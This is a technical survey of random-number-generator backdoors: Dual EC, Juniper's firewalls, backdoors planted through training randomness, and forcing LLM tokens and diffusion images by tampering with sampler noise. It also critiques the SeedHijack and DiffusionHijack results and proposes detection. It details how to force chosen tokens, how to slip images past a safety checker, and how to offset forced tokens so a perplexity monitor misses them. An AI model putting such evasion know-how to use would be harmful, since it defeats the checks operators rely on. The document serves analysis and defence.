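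Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve instead of powers. Two points on such a curve can be added to give a third, and sP means the point P added to itself s times. Computing sP is quick, but finding s from P and sP is infeasible. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. With x( ) for a point's first coordinate, s for the state and r for the raw output, the generator computes:

s₁ = x(s₀P), r₁ = x(s₁Q)

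s₂ = x(s₁P), r₂ = x(s₂Q)

It drops 16 of the 256 bits of each r and outputs the other 30 bytes. Now suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. They can recover the state as follows:

1. Take 30 bytes of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits.
2. For each possibility, look for a point on the curve with that first coordinate. The right one is s₁Q or its mirror image, and either will do.
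3. Multiply the point by d. Since d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P, the first coordinate of the result is the next state, s₂.
4. Compute the output that would follow from this state, and discard the candidates that do not match what the generator really produced next.

### Standardisation and withdrawal

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs how this design became a standard. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the design. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Johnson also wrote that there was a safer way to generate Q, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and did not allow Johnson to discuss it publicly.

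Researchers criticised the design of Dual EC well before the backdoor became public. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and two papers in 2006 showed that its output was measurably biased. NIST standardised it that June anyway. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points, but products that did so could not get the certification that US government buyers required. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described how someone who knew d could recover the generator's state. NIST told critics it had no evidence that anyone knew d.

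Dual EC remained in dozens of commercial products, and the security company RSA made it the default in its BSAFE library. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that included making Dual EC the default. In September 2013 newspapers reported on classified documents that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014) removed the algorithm, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) call the removal one of the most significant changes in the final version.

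Nobody has published d for the standard points, so the evidence that the NSA kept it is circumstantial. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and had expected others to avoid it because it was ugly and slow. He also challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in practice.

Bernstein and colleagues report that they and others replaced the points in several security libraries with points whose secret they knew, and then attacked encrypted web connections. On a cluster with 16 processors, the attack took less than three seconds against one version of BSAFE and about an hour against another. Against Microsoft's library it took up to three hours. The times differed mainly because the libraries revealed different amounts of raw output. One exposed 30 consecutive bytes, which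 left 16 bits to guess, while another exposed 28, which left 32.

The Dual EC backdoor would be hard to exploit through a chatbot's text alone. The attack becomes impractical when the attacker sees fewer than about 26 bytes of one generator output, and a token usually reveals a few bits at most. An attacker could still use the backdoor if the same generator also produced session identifiers or other numbers that the server sends out in full.

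### Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which companies use to encrypt traffic between offices. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* describes how outside researchers took apart dozens of versions of the software to find out what had happened.

Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, with its own choice of Q. The company said this was safe because a second generator processed the output before anyone saw it, but the second generator never ran. A loop was supposed to call it until it had filled 32 bytes, but a function that ran just before the loop had already set the loop's counter to 32. The same function had left Dual EC output in the space meant for the final result, so the firewall used that instead. In the same release, Juniper lengthened the random values that the firewall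 sends openly when it sets up a connection from 20 bytes, which would have revealed too little for the attack, to 32.

In 2012 somebody with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q and changed the expected result of the known-answer test so that the test still passed. Juniper shipped the altered Q in official releases for about three years, and anyone who knew the matching d could decrypt customers' traffic. Researchers tested this by installing their own Q on a firewall they had bought, and they decrypted connections in all three configurations they tried.

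The outputs before and after the change were indistinguishable to anyone without d, so testing them could not have revealed the change. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that the second generator, which it believed was in use, never ran. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q. The company has never explained how it chose that point, so outsiders cannot tell whether someone also knows the secret for it.

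The case shows that a small change could be enough to compromise AI software. The attacker altered a constant that already looked arbitrary. The company itself built and released the altered file, so a deployer comparing the product with the official release would have found no difference.

### The link to public-key encryption

Dual EC has the structure of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the private key can read it. Q and P serve as the public key and d as the private key. Dodis and colleagues proved more generally that backdoored generators exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look like random bits.

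In one direction, the proof turns encryption into a backdoored generator. At each step, the generator computes its next state, encrypts it, and outputs the ciphertext. These outputs look random to outsiders, but the designer can decrypt any one of them to learn the state. In the other direction, the proof turns a backdoored generator into an encryption scheme. The sender transmits the generator's output to send a 1 and truly random bits to send a 0, and only someone who holds the backdoor's secret can tell the two apart.

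The required encryption schemes already exist, so such generators can be built today. Some would suit an attacker better than Dual EC did, because outsiders would find no bias in the output. Dodis and colleagues also constructed a generator in which the attacker can use one output to work out any earlier or later output about a quarter of the time.

The theorem suggests that code reviewers should ask for an explanation of any large fixed moduli or curve points, because an ordinary generator doesn't need public-key mathematics. Saarinen gives the example of a generator in a 2011 international standard that is based on the product of two large primes. The standard prints the products but not the primes, and whoever chose the primes may be able to run the generator backwards. This check is less useful for closed chips and compiled libraries, where an attacker may be able to hide a fixed AES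 key well enough to use that instead.

A deployer who distrusts a generator can hash its output, which destroys the structure that the Dual EC attack relies on. Dodis and colleagues show that a designer who knows in advance which hash the deployer will use can still build in a backdoor. The malicious generator first encrypts its own state for the designer. It then draws a candidate output, hashes it and checks whether the first bit of the hash matches the first bit of the encrypted state. If the bits differ, it draws again, on average about once per output. Each later output carries the next bit of the encrypted state in the same way. After a few hundred outputs, the designer can assemble the encrypted state from the hashes and decrypt it.

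The same method could in principle leak a generator's state through a narrow channel, such as the choice of tokens. A sampler would be harder to use as a channel than a fixed hash because the probabilities change with every token, and Dodis and colleagues did not study samplers.

Hashing the generator's output protects against a backdoor if the deployer mixes in a random value, called a salt, that the designer could not know when building the generator. This holds even if the attacker learns the salt later. One version of the proof treats the hash as an ideal random function, and another relies on a strong assumption about real hash functions. Encrypting the output under a key that the attacker later learns does not help, because the attacker can decrypt it. If the key stays secret, standard keyed functions are enough, but a deployer with a good secret key could use it to seed a trusted generator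 instead.

Fresh entropy stops an attacker from predicting numbers beyond the next refresh, but *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) showed that a generator can still be built so that one output reveals numbers from before several earlier refreshes. Earlier work had shown that no fixed function can reliably repair a single suspect generator, so *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* (Ball, Dodis and Goldin, 2023) studies repairs that combine the outputs of several.

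### Backdoors planted through training randomness

A trainer can also use random numbers to hide a backdoor in the model itself. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who hires an outside company to train a classifier. The company uses the client's data and the agreed algorithm but tampers with the random numbers only.

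The main example is a simple type of model based on random Fourier features. Its first layer multiplies the input by random weights and takes cosines of the results, and training adjusts only how the model combines the cosines. The honest algorithm draws the random weights from a bell curve. The malicious trainer picks a secret direction and draws weights whose components along it cluster around evenly spaced values.

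A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose the components along the secret direction are all close to a whole number plus a half, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. Moving an input one unit in that direction then adds about that many full turns to the angle inside each cosine. The extra half turn flips the sign of every cosine, so a classifier that decides by the sign of their weighted sum reverses its answer. Anyone who knows the direction can do this to essentially any input, even though the weights look to everyone else as though they came from a bell curve.

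Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honest one, even with access to the finished model, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids, are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers rely on related assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second construction, for a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common type), relies on the planted clique problem being hard. That problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

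These proofs are about simple models. Training a large language model changes all its weights, and the proofs do not show that a pattern planted in the starting values would survive. The attack also has to fit the learning algorithm, so someone who tampers with a general-purpose generator would need to recognise when a program is drawing the relevant weights. The attack is much easier for a company that trains the model itself.

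The client can block this route by choosing the seed and requiring a standard generator. The client can then recompute the random weights and compare them with the trainer's. A malicious trainer can't use the planted weights, because the generator would not produce them from that seed. A list of the random numbers from the trainer would not be enough, because a tampered list looks just as good as a genuine one.

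Cruder attacks on training need no hidden mathematical structure. Prabhu and colleagues summarise research in which attackers changed the order of the training examples, which can slow learning, plant a backdoor or make a model less accurate for particular groups of people. Other attackers biased the random cropping and recolouring of training images, or altered the initial weights. Altering the weights requires some knowledge of the network's design but none of its data. The attack on dropout described earlier makes a model neglect chosen classes. Some of these changes leave statistical traces, as when a dropout layer keeps switching off the same parts of the network. The order of the data is harder to judge, because a fair shuffle is equally likely to produce any order. An attacker could try a million seeds, keep the one whose order does the most damage, and use it in an unmodified generator,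 whose output would pass the usual tests.

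## Forcing the output of text and image generators

An attacker who controls a trained model's random numbers can choose its next word directly, whereas one who tampers with training cannot be sure what the model will learn. Which words the attacker can force depends on how the sampler uses random numbers to select a word.

### One random number per token

Suppose a model that advises patients has written "Take one tablet every" and gives four possible next tokens these probabilities:

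| Token | Probability | Running total | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 to 0.70 |
| morning | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| evening | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| hour | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1 |

The customer-support agent described earlier used inverse-CDF sampling (CDF stands for cumulative distribution function, the running total in the table). With pᵢ for the probability of token i and u for the random number, the rule is:

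F(t) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ

Choose the smallest t for which F(t) > u.

An honest generator produces a number above 0.99 about once in a hundred draws, so the model would output the instruction to take a tablet every hour for about one patient in a hundred. An attacker who replaces u with 0.995 makes the model output it every time. You et al. calculate the replacement by adding half the target token's probability to the running total just before that token, which here gives 0.99 + 0.005. Aiming for the middle of the range leaves room for rounding errors.

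The attacker has to know the probabilities, because the ranges change at every step. After a different sentence, 0.995 might select a harmless word. The ranges also depend on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. In the customer-support example, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that the probability of a denial rises from 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 to 7.9% at a temperature of 2. At temperature zero, the sampler takes the most likely token without using a random number, so the attacker has no number to replace.

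### One random number per candidate

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that most modern programs for serving language models use Gumbel-max sampling, the method by which vLLM gives every token its own random number. Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, give the formula that turns a uniform number uᵢ between 0 and 1 into "Gumbel noise" gᵢ:

gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

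The sampler adds this noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest total. About 98% of noise values lie between −1.5 and 4.6. The table shows one possible draw for the tablet example, and what happens if an attacker changes one noise value.

| Token | ln pᵢ | Honest noise | Total | Altered noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | −0.36 | 0.30 | **−0.06** | 0.30 | −0.06 |
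| morning | −1.61 | 1.10 | −0.51 | 1.10 | −0.51 |
| evening | −2.41 | −0.40 | −2.81 | −0.40 | −2.81 |
| hour | −4.61 | 0.90 | −3.71 | 5.00 | **0.39** |

For "hour" to beat "day", its noise must exceed the noise for "day" by more than ln(0.70/0.01) = ln 70, or about 4.25. Untampered noise produces a gap that large about once in 71 draws. "Hour" also has to beat the other two tokens, which lowers its chance to exactly one in 100.

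This procedure reproduces the model's probabilities. Princeton LIPS's *The Gumbel-Max Trick for Discrete Distributions* notes that it is equivalent to the usual way of sampling, although it never constructs the distribution. The reason is easier to see in vLLM's version, which divides each probability pᵢ by a noise value Eᵢ = −ln uᵢ, which follows an exponential distribution, and picks the token with the largest result. The logarithm of pᵢ/Eᵢ is ln pᵢ + gᵢ, so both versions pick the same token. That token also has the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ, which behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that rings pᵢ times a minute on average, so the sampler picks the token whose alarm rings first. The alarm for "day" rings 70 times as often as the one for "hour", so it is 70 times as likely to ring first.

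Gumbel-max sampling can make the attack easier. You et al. say their attacker needs to know the token probabilities, which is true for inverse-CDF sampling. With vLLM's method, an attacker could set the target token's noise Eᵢ to a tiny value, such as 10⁻³⁰, and leave the other tokens' noise unchanged. The sampler would then choose the target unless its probability was vanishingly small. The attacker would only need to know the token's index in the vocabulary and when to act.

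No random number can select a token whose probability is zero, and many operators give much of the vocabulary zero probability at every step. With the top-p setting, the sampler keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. At a top-p of 0.95, the tablet example keeps "day", "morning" and "evening", which add up to 0.99, and removes "hour". The sampler rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so u = 0.995 now selects "evening". In Gumbel-max sampling, a removed token has a score of minus infinity, and adding noise does not change that.

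### How close a hook can get to the noise

Whether a simple hook can change the noise depends on where the program generates it. When vLLM samples through PyTorch, it fills a table with noise, using one row for each request and one column for each token. A hook on the function that fills the table could alter a column and so force the same token in every conversation the server is processing at that moment. To target one customer, the hook would also have to identify that customer's row.

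vLLM's current code often takes another route on NVIDIA's graphics chips. If the operator has set top-k or top-p, it can pass the model's scores to a compiled library, FlashInfer, which does the sampling itself. FlashInfer does not support separate seeds for individual requests, so vLLM returns to the PyTorch route whenever a request comes with its own seed. A customer who sets a seed to make an answer repeatable may therefore also make it easier to tamper with.

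On ordinary processors, vLLM draws a seed for each request at every step, and compiled code generates the noise from it. A hook in Python could change this seed but not the noise itself. The attacker would have to try seeds until one selected the target token, which would take about 100 attempts for a token with a probability of 0.01. There are 2³¹ possible seeds (about two billion), so a token with a probability far below one in two billion may have no seed that selects it. This search requires access to the token probabilities.

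vLLM is more exposed on one type of AMD graphics chip. There, if no request has its own seed and the operator uses neither top-k nor top-p, vLLM can draw a single row of noise and use it for all requests in the batch to save computation. Altering one value in that row would then affect every customer with a request in the batch.

*FlashSampling* goes furthest in the other direction by never writing the model's full list of scores to the chip's main memory. Its program calculates the scores for one part of the vocabulary at a time, adds the noise on the chip and keeps only the best candidate from each part. Ruiz and colleagues designed it for speed, and measured up to 10% less time per token in vLLM. It would also hinder a Python hook, which could not read the probabilities or the noise. The attacker could still change the seed, replace the compiled program, or alter the token after the program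 outputs it.

### The SeedHijack experiments

You et al. call their attack SeedHijack. They tested it on GPT-2 with 20 prompts, including news stories, computer code, dialogue and fiction. They ran each prompt three times at every combination of three temperatures (0.7, 1.0 and 1.5) and three top-p settings (0.9, 0.95 and 1.0), which gives the 540 trials mentioned earlier. A trial counted as a success only if the model produced every token of the attacker's target text. The attack succeeded in 538 trials (99.6%).

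The sampler in these tests was probably not PyTorch's own. The attack replaces one uniform number per token, but PyTorch's sampling function, multinomial, does not work that way. A user of PyTorch's forum, Abhishek, in *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator*, had noticed that it picked the same option from four different sets of probabilities when the seed was the same. The option's probability was between 9% and 14%, while another option's was between 35% and 43%. K. Frank explained in a reply that multinomial uses exponential noise in the same way as vLLM. The same seed gave the same noise, which happened to favour that option each time. (This is also useful to an attacker who can only choose the seed, because a well-chosen seed may still work if the probabilities turn out slightly different from what the attacker expected.)

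You et al. blame both failures on rounding. Their software stored numbers in a format that cannot reliably represent ranges narrower than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and they say the target's probability had fallen below that. This is plausible for the failure at a top-p of 1.0, but it can't explain the one at 0.9. When top-p is 0.9, the least likely token that the sampler keeps and all the tokens it discards have a combined probability of more than 0.1. None of the discarded tokens is likelier than that kept token, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so every token the sampler keeps must have a probability of at least 0.1/50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 17 times the limit. Top-p had probably removed the target altogether.

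The success rate at a top-p of 0.9 also raises doubts about how freely the attacker could choose the text. If GPT-2 wrote 20 tokens without the filter, each would have roughly a nine in ten chance of being one the filter allows, so all 20 would pass only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A text written by an attacker would usually do worse, yet the attack succeeded in 179 of 180 trials at this setting. You and colleagues mention that they only targeted tokens with "non-negligible probability". If the target texts were also very short, or consisted of words the model was likely to use anyway, that would explain the result. In that case, the 99.6% measures how reliably the replacement number selects an available token, not how often an attacker could make GPT-2 write a text of their choice.

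They also tested four newer models, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. Two were versions of Qwen2 that had gone through alignment training, which uses examples and human ratings to make a model helpful and discourage harmful answers. The other two had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The attack succeeded in all 720 trials.

This is to be expected, because alignment training changes the probabilities and the attack takes place after the model has calculated them. If training reduces the probability of a harmful word from 0.2 to 0.001, the range of random numbers that selects it becomes 200 times narrower, but an attacker who can see the range can still choose a number inside it. In systems that use top-p, however, training may push a harmful word so far down the list that the filter removes it, and then no random number can select it. For these systems, You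 et al. go too far in concluding that alignment offers no defence at all. Their trials counted matching tokens and did not report whether the target texts were harmful, so they don't show how often the filter would remove words needed for text that alignment training is meant to prevent.

### What the random numbers add to the attack

In the first step of SeedHijack, as You et al. describe it, the attacker works out the generator's internal state. The attack then discards the number that the generator would have produced and returns its own, so it doesn't need the seed, despite its name.

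Their claim that the Mersenne Twister is the default in PyTorch, vLLM and other leading software therefore matters less than it seems. It is also wrong for most large deployments, because most language models run on graphics chips, for which Prabhu et al. list Philox as PyTorch's default. You et al. ran their own experiments on a graphics card.

A more serious objection is that the attacker hardly needs the random numbers. Somebody whose code runs inside the sampler and can read the probabilities could replace the token after the sampler has chosen it. This is simpler, and it also works at temperature zero and for words that top-p has removed. You and colleagues argue that their method is more covert than tampering with the output because it leaves the model's scores and probabilities unchanged. But replacing the token afterwards also leaves them unchanged, and the reader sees the same text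 in both cases.

Tampering with the random number has some advantages over swapping the token directly. The malicious code can sit in a random number library, which people may inspect less carefully than the code that produces the answers. The tampering also passes an audit that only checks each logged random number against the token it selected. A substituted 0.995 is consistent with the token "hour", whereas swapping only the token would leave a mismatch, such as 0.3 logged with "hour". Replaying from the recorded seed with a clean copy of the generator would expose both attacks, because the clean copy would not produce 0.995 at that point.

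### Spotting forced text

You et al. describe the attack as undetectable by methods that inspect the model's weights, its scores or the text's perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model). They are right about the weights and scores, which the attack does not change, but the text can be checked. Anyone with the same model can feed it the prompt and the answer and get the probability of each token in the answer. This takes a single pass and doesn't require the seed. Karvonen et al. say that models often process finished text three to five times faster than they generate it.

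If an attacker forces 20 tokens in a row, each with a probability of 0.01, the whole passage has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. This isn't suspicious in itself, because every long text is improbable. But if the model faced the four probabilities from the tablet example at every step, a typical honest passage of 20 tokens would have a probability of about one in 18 million. The forced passage is detectable because it is so much less probable than that. The usual measure is the sum of −ln p over all the tokens, which would be about 17, give or take 4, for honest passages and 92 for the forced one. The perplexity would typically be 2.3 for honest text, compared with 100 for the forced text. A perplexity monitor would fail to detect this only if it didn't take into account which tokens the sampler had actually chosen.

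Tests of this kind can detect much smaller disturbances. Karvonen and colleagues built a faulty sampler that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random between the two most likely candidates. They computed the output's average −ln p (its cross-entropy) over batches of up to 10,000 tokens. This reliably distinguished the faulty sampler from correct ones, even for a model on which their main method, a replay check called Token-DiFR, had difficulty detecting the same fault.

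But an attacker who expects the test can prepare for it. Karvonen and colleagues defeated the cross-entropy test by adjusting the temperature of an altered model until its average score matched the honest model's. Someone who controls every random number could similarly offset improbable tokens with predictable ones. In the tablet example, forcing a token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 3.8 more to the score than an average token does, while forcing the likeliest token adds about 0.48 less. About eight of the likeliest tokens would offset one rare one, so the attacker could hide 20 forced words among about 160 very predictable ones. A monitor that looked for runs of unusually improbable tokens would still find the forced words, even though the average looked normal.

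The attacker can also force fewer tokens. An AI agent acts on what it writes, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that changing one token can change the agent's tool call and then the outcome. The support agent they describe would deny about one request in 53 without any attack. No analysis of the text can prove that an attacker forced a single denial for a particular customer, because an untampered sampler would sometimes produce the same denial. Forcing 20 denials in every 100 requests would stand out, since the operator should expect about two.

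Choosing the seed is harder still to detect. Suppose an attacker generates 1,000 honest answers with different seeds and uses the seed that gave the most convenient one. A test that wrongly flags one honest answer in a million has at most a one in 1,000 chance of flagging any of them, so the chosen answer will almost certainly pass. But the attacker gives up a lot of control, because they can only choose among answers the model was reasonably likely to write. In general, the further an attacker pushes a text from what the model would have written, the easier they are to catch.

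All of this assumes that somebody checks. With a closed model, only the provider has the weights, so customers can't score the answers themselves, and providers don't always notice faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being selected. It went undetected for weeks, even though it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An attacker who forced an occasional word would leave far less obvious signs.

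### How starting noise determines a picture

Image generators use more random numbers and give an attacker a different kind of control. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels starts as a block of 16,384 random numbers, called noise. At each step, a neural network estimates how much of the current block is noise, and the program removes some of that noise. After about 50 steps, another network turns the block into a picture.

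In a common method called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), each step has two parts. The program first estimates what the finished block would look like, then adds back a smaller amount of noise:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε) / √αₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε + σₜ · z

Here xₜ is the current block and ε, which also depends on the prompt, is the network's estimate of the noise in that block. The value of αₜ is set in advance and rises from near 0 to near 1 as the picture emerges. The last term adds fresh random noise z, in an amount set by σₜ.

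For example, suppose a single number in the block is xₜ = 1, with αₜ = 0.36, αₜ₋₁ = 0.64 and σₜ = 0, and the network estimates the noise at 0.5. Then x̂₀ = (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1, and the next value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If a different prompt leads the network to estimate the noise at 0.8, x̂₀ is 0.6 and the next value is 0.96.

With σₜ = 0, no randomness is added after the starting noise is drawn. The same noise and prompt therefore always produce the same picture if the model, the number of steps and the other settings are also unchanged. Because the prompt affects every step, an attacker who controls only the noise can only partly determine the picture.

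Some users prefer a version that adds fresh noise at each step, in an amount controlled by a setting called η (eta). At η = 0.5, the first calculation above would give about 1.07 plus 0.25 times a new random number. An attacker who wants a particular picture then has to control these new random numbers as well.

### The DiffusionHijack experiments

*DiffusionHijack*, by three of the SeedHijack researchers and a colleague, describes two ways to control the noise. In the fixed-noise version, a hook replaces the function that supplies the starting noise and always returns the same block. The fixed-seed version makes the program use a generator with a seed the attacker has chosen. This also determines the fresh noise at later steps, so it works when η is above zero. In the terms used earlier, the first version is substitution and the second is seed control.

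The experiments used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how alike two pictures were. SSIM compares small patches of the pictures and gives 1 if they are identical. The attacked program ran 10 times for each of 10 prompts, and the SSIM was 1.00 in all 100 trials on each of three Stable Diffusion models. It remained 1.00 with the fixed-seed version at η = 0.2 and η = 0.5. Ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model used for most of the tests, had an average SSIM of 0.18.

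An SSIM of 1.00 shows that the attack makes the program's output repeatable, as users do themselves when they fix a seed to recreate a picture. The paper also claims that the attacker can force an image of their choice, but it gives no method for finding starting noise that leads to a given image. An attacker who knew the prompt could generate many pictures and keep the noise that produced the most useful one. If one in 10,000 pictures for that prompt had the feature the attacker wanted, finding it would take between 8 and 14 hours on the graphics card used in the tests, at three to five seconds per picture. This could be a practical way to get an embarrassing or misleading picture that the model sometimes produces anyway, but it would not turn a request for a cat on a windowsill into an arbitrary photograph.

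The attacker would also have to guess the user's prompt and settings. A different image size requires a block of a different size, and changing the number of steps or one word of the prompt alters the calculation.

The results were much weaker when the attacker did not know the prompt. The table shows the average SSIM on Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Guidance" sets how closely the picture should follow the prompt.

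| Guidance | Fixed starting noise | Unpredictable starting noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.279 | 0.066 |
| 3.0 | 0.256 | 0.091 |
| 7.5 | 0.222 | 0.109 |

The fixed noise clearly has some effect, since similarity is at least twice as high in every row, but the pictures are still very different. The main experiments also used a guidance of 7.5, and there the ordinary pictures scored 0.18, not far below the attack's 0.22. The two baselines probably differ because the main experiments compared pictures made from the same prompt, while these experiments compared pictures made from different prompts. If so, fixing the noise makes pictures of two different subjects about as similar as two ordinary pictures of the same subject.

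Baseline SSIM also varies between models. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, ordinary pictures with no attack had an average SSIM of 0.40, higher than any of the attack results in the table. An SSIM between 0.22 and 0.28 therefore does little to show whether a viewer would recognise anything the attacker intended, and the experiments did not include viewers. The results do not support the paper's statement that the attack "operates independently of the user's prompt".

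The fixed-noise version of the attack is easy to notice in ordinary use, although the paper calls the attack "inherently undetectable" because the model's weights stay the same and the pictures look normal. People often ask for several versions of a picture, and the attacked program would give them exact copies. One of the paper's illustrations shows three identical cats from three runs of the same prompt. An operator could test for the attack in less than a minute by sending a prompt twice without a seed and comparing the files, because untampered starting noise with 16,384 values should never repeat.

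A more careful attacker would activate the hook only for a particular prompt. But a function that supplies noise normally receives only the size of the block and perhaps a generator, so the malicious code would have to find the prompt elsewhere in the program's memory or intercept a second function. Code that already runs inside the program can do this, but the attack is then more than a simple change to the random numbers. The attacker could also prepare a long list of suitable seeds and use a different one each time. The pictures would then vary as users expect, and detecting the attack would require a replay check or a close look at the code.

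### The safety-checker results

Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker, which inspects each finished picture. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. The checker blocks a picture if its list is too similar to that of a forbidden concept. *DiffusionHijack* reports that pictures from the fixed-noise attack passed the checker in 100% of 50 trials and those from the fixed-seed attack in 98%. The paper labels the intended pictures as unsafe for work.

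A high pass rate here is a sign of danger only if the pictures were harmful, because a checker is supposed to let harmless pictures through. The paper reports no independent judgement of whether they were harmful, such as ratings by people or by a second classifier. It also gives no pass rate for ordinary pictures from the same prompts. If 98% of those passed too, the attack would have made no difference.

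The attack also leaves the checker working, and it examines the finished picture in the same way wherever the noise came from. The paper explains that the attacker can select starting noise whose pictures stay below the checker's threshold. This amounts to searching for the checker's mistakes in advance, which anyone who can run the model and the checker can do without touching a random number generator. The tampering adds a way to deliver such a picture to somebody who didn't ask for it. This is a real danger if the attacker knows the prompt, but the success rate then depends on how many mistakes the checker makes and how long the attacker searches.

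As further evidence, the paper reports how far the pictures strayed from the user's prompt. It gives the average "cosine distance" between CLIP's representations of the prompt and the picture as 2.6 for the fixed-noise attack and 2.2 for the fixed-seed attack. Both averages are impossible. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and a cosine is never below −1, so the distance can't exceed 2. The figures may come from some other measure or from a mistake in the calculation. Even if they were correct, they would be weak evidence of the attack's effect, because the paper gives no comparable figure for unattacked pictures.

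## False robustness certificates and removable privacy noise

An attacker can also use random numbers to invalidate robustness certificates and privacy guarantees, which is harder to notice than forcing a model to produce a particular sentence or picture.

### How randomised smoothing certifies a prediction

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. It also gives a distance within which no alteration can change that answer. If one class wins the vote by a wide margin, a small alteration can't change the result, because the noisy copies of the altered image look much like those of the original.

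Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far the image can move before the vote could change:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the winning class and p₂ is that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. On a bell curve, 90% of values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. Engineers usually assume the worst case, in which all the remaining probability goes to the runner-up. The formula then becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

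With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With p = 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Anyone who can make the vote look more unanimous can therefore nearly double the radius without changing the model.

The radius measures the total change across all the numbers in an image. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. A change of 0.64 can move every value by about 0.012, or 3 steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

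Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the engineer estimates it from a sample, often of 10,000 noisy copies, and uses a cautious lower bound. The certificate then holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, states that this requires the noise samples to be independent and to all come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

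### Why altered noise gives a false radius

Dahiya and colleagues imagine an analyst who looks for enemy tanks in satellite images and uses smoothing to check how reliable each detection is. An attacker may want to raise the radius so that the analyst trusts a detection that camouflage could easily change. Lowering it can also help the attacker, because the analyst then wastes computing time on more samples or discards a correct detection.

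Suppose an image is a single number, 0, and the classifier labels anything above −0.25 "tank". The nearest point where the label changes is 0.25 away. With untampered noise and σ = 0.25, about 84% of the noisy copies stay above −0.25. Since Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, the formula gives a radius of about 0.25, which matches the true distance.

Now the attacker makes all the noise positive. Every copy stays above −0.25, so the vote is unanimous. From 10,000 unanimous votes, the engineer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80. This radius is false because it includes −0.5, and if the image were moved there, the classifier would label only 16% of its copies "tank" under honest noise and only 32% under the tampered noise.

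The same tampering lowers the radius if the boundary is on the other side. With a boundary at +0.25, positive noise pushes 32% of the copies across it instead of 16%, and the certified radius falls to 0.12. A real image has boundaries in many directions, so the same tampering can raise some certificates and lower others.

### The attack on NumPy's generator

Dahiya and colleagues first replaced the noise function outright, using, for example, only positive values. They then hid similar changes deeper, in the function that produces raw 64-bit integers for PCG64, NumPy's default generator. NumPy turns each integer into a bell-curve value by dividing the area under the curve into slices of equal area. Eight of the bits choose a slice, one sets the sign and the other 55 set the position within the slice. The researchers built an attack on each group of bits:

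- The sign attack turns some negative values positive.
- The slice attack halves some of the slice numbers, which pulls the noise towards zero. The copies then resemble the original image more than σ implies, and the classifier agrees with itself more often.
- The position attack rewrites the 55 position bits so that fewer values fall near the middle of the curve.

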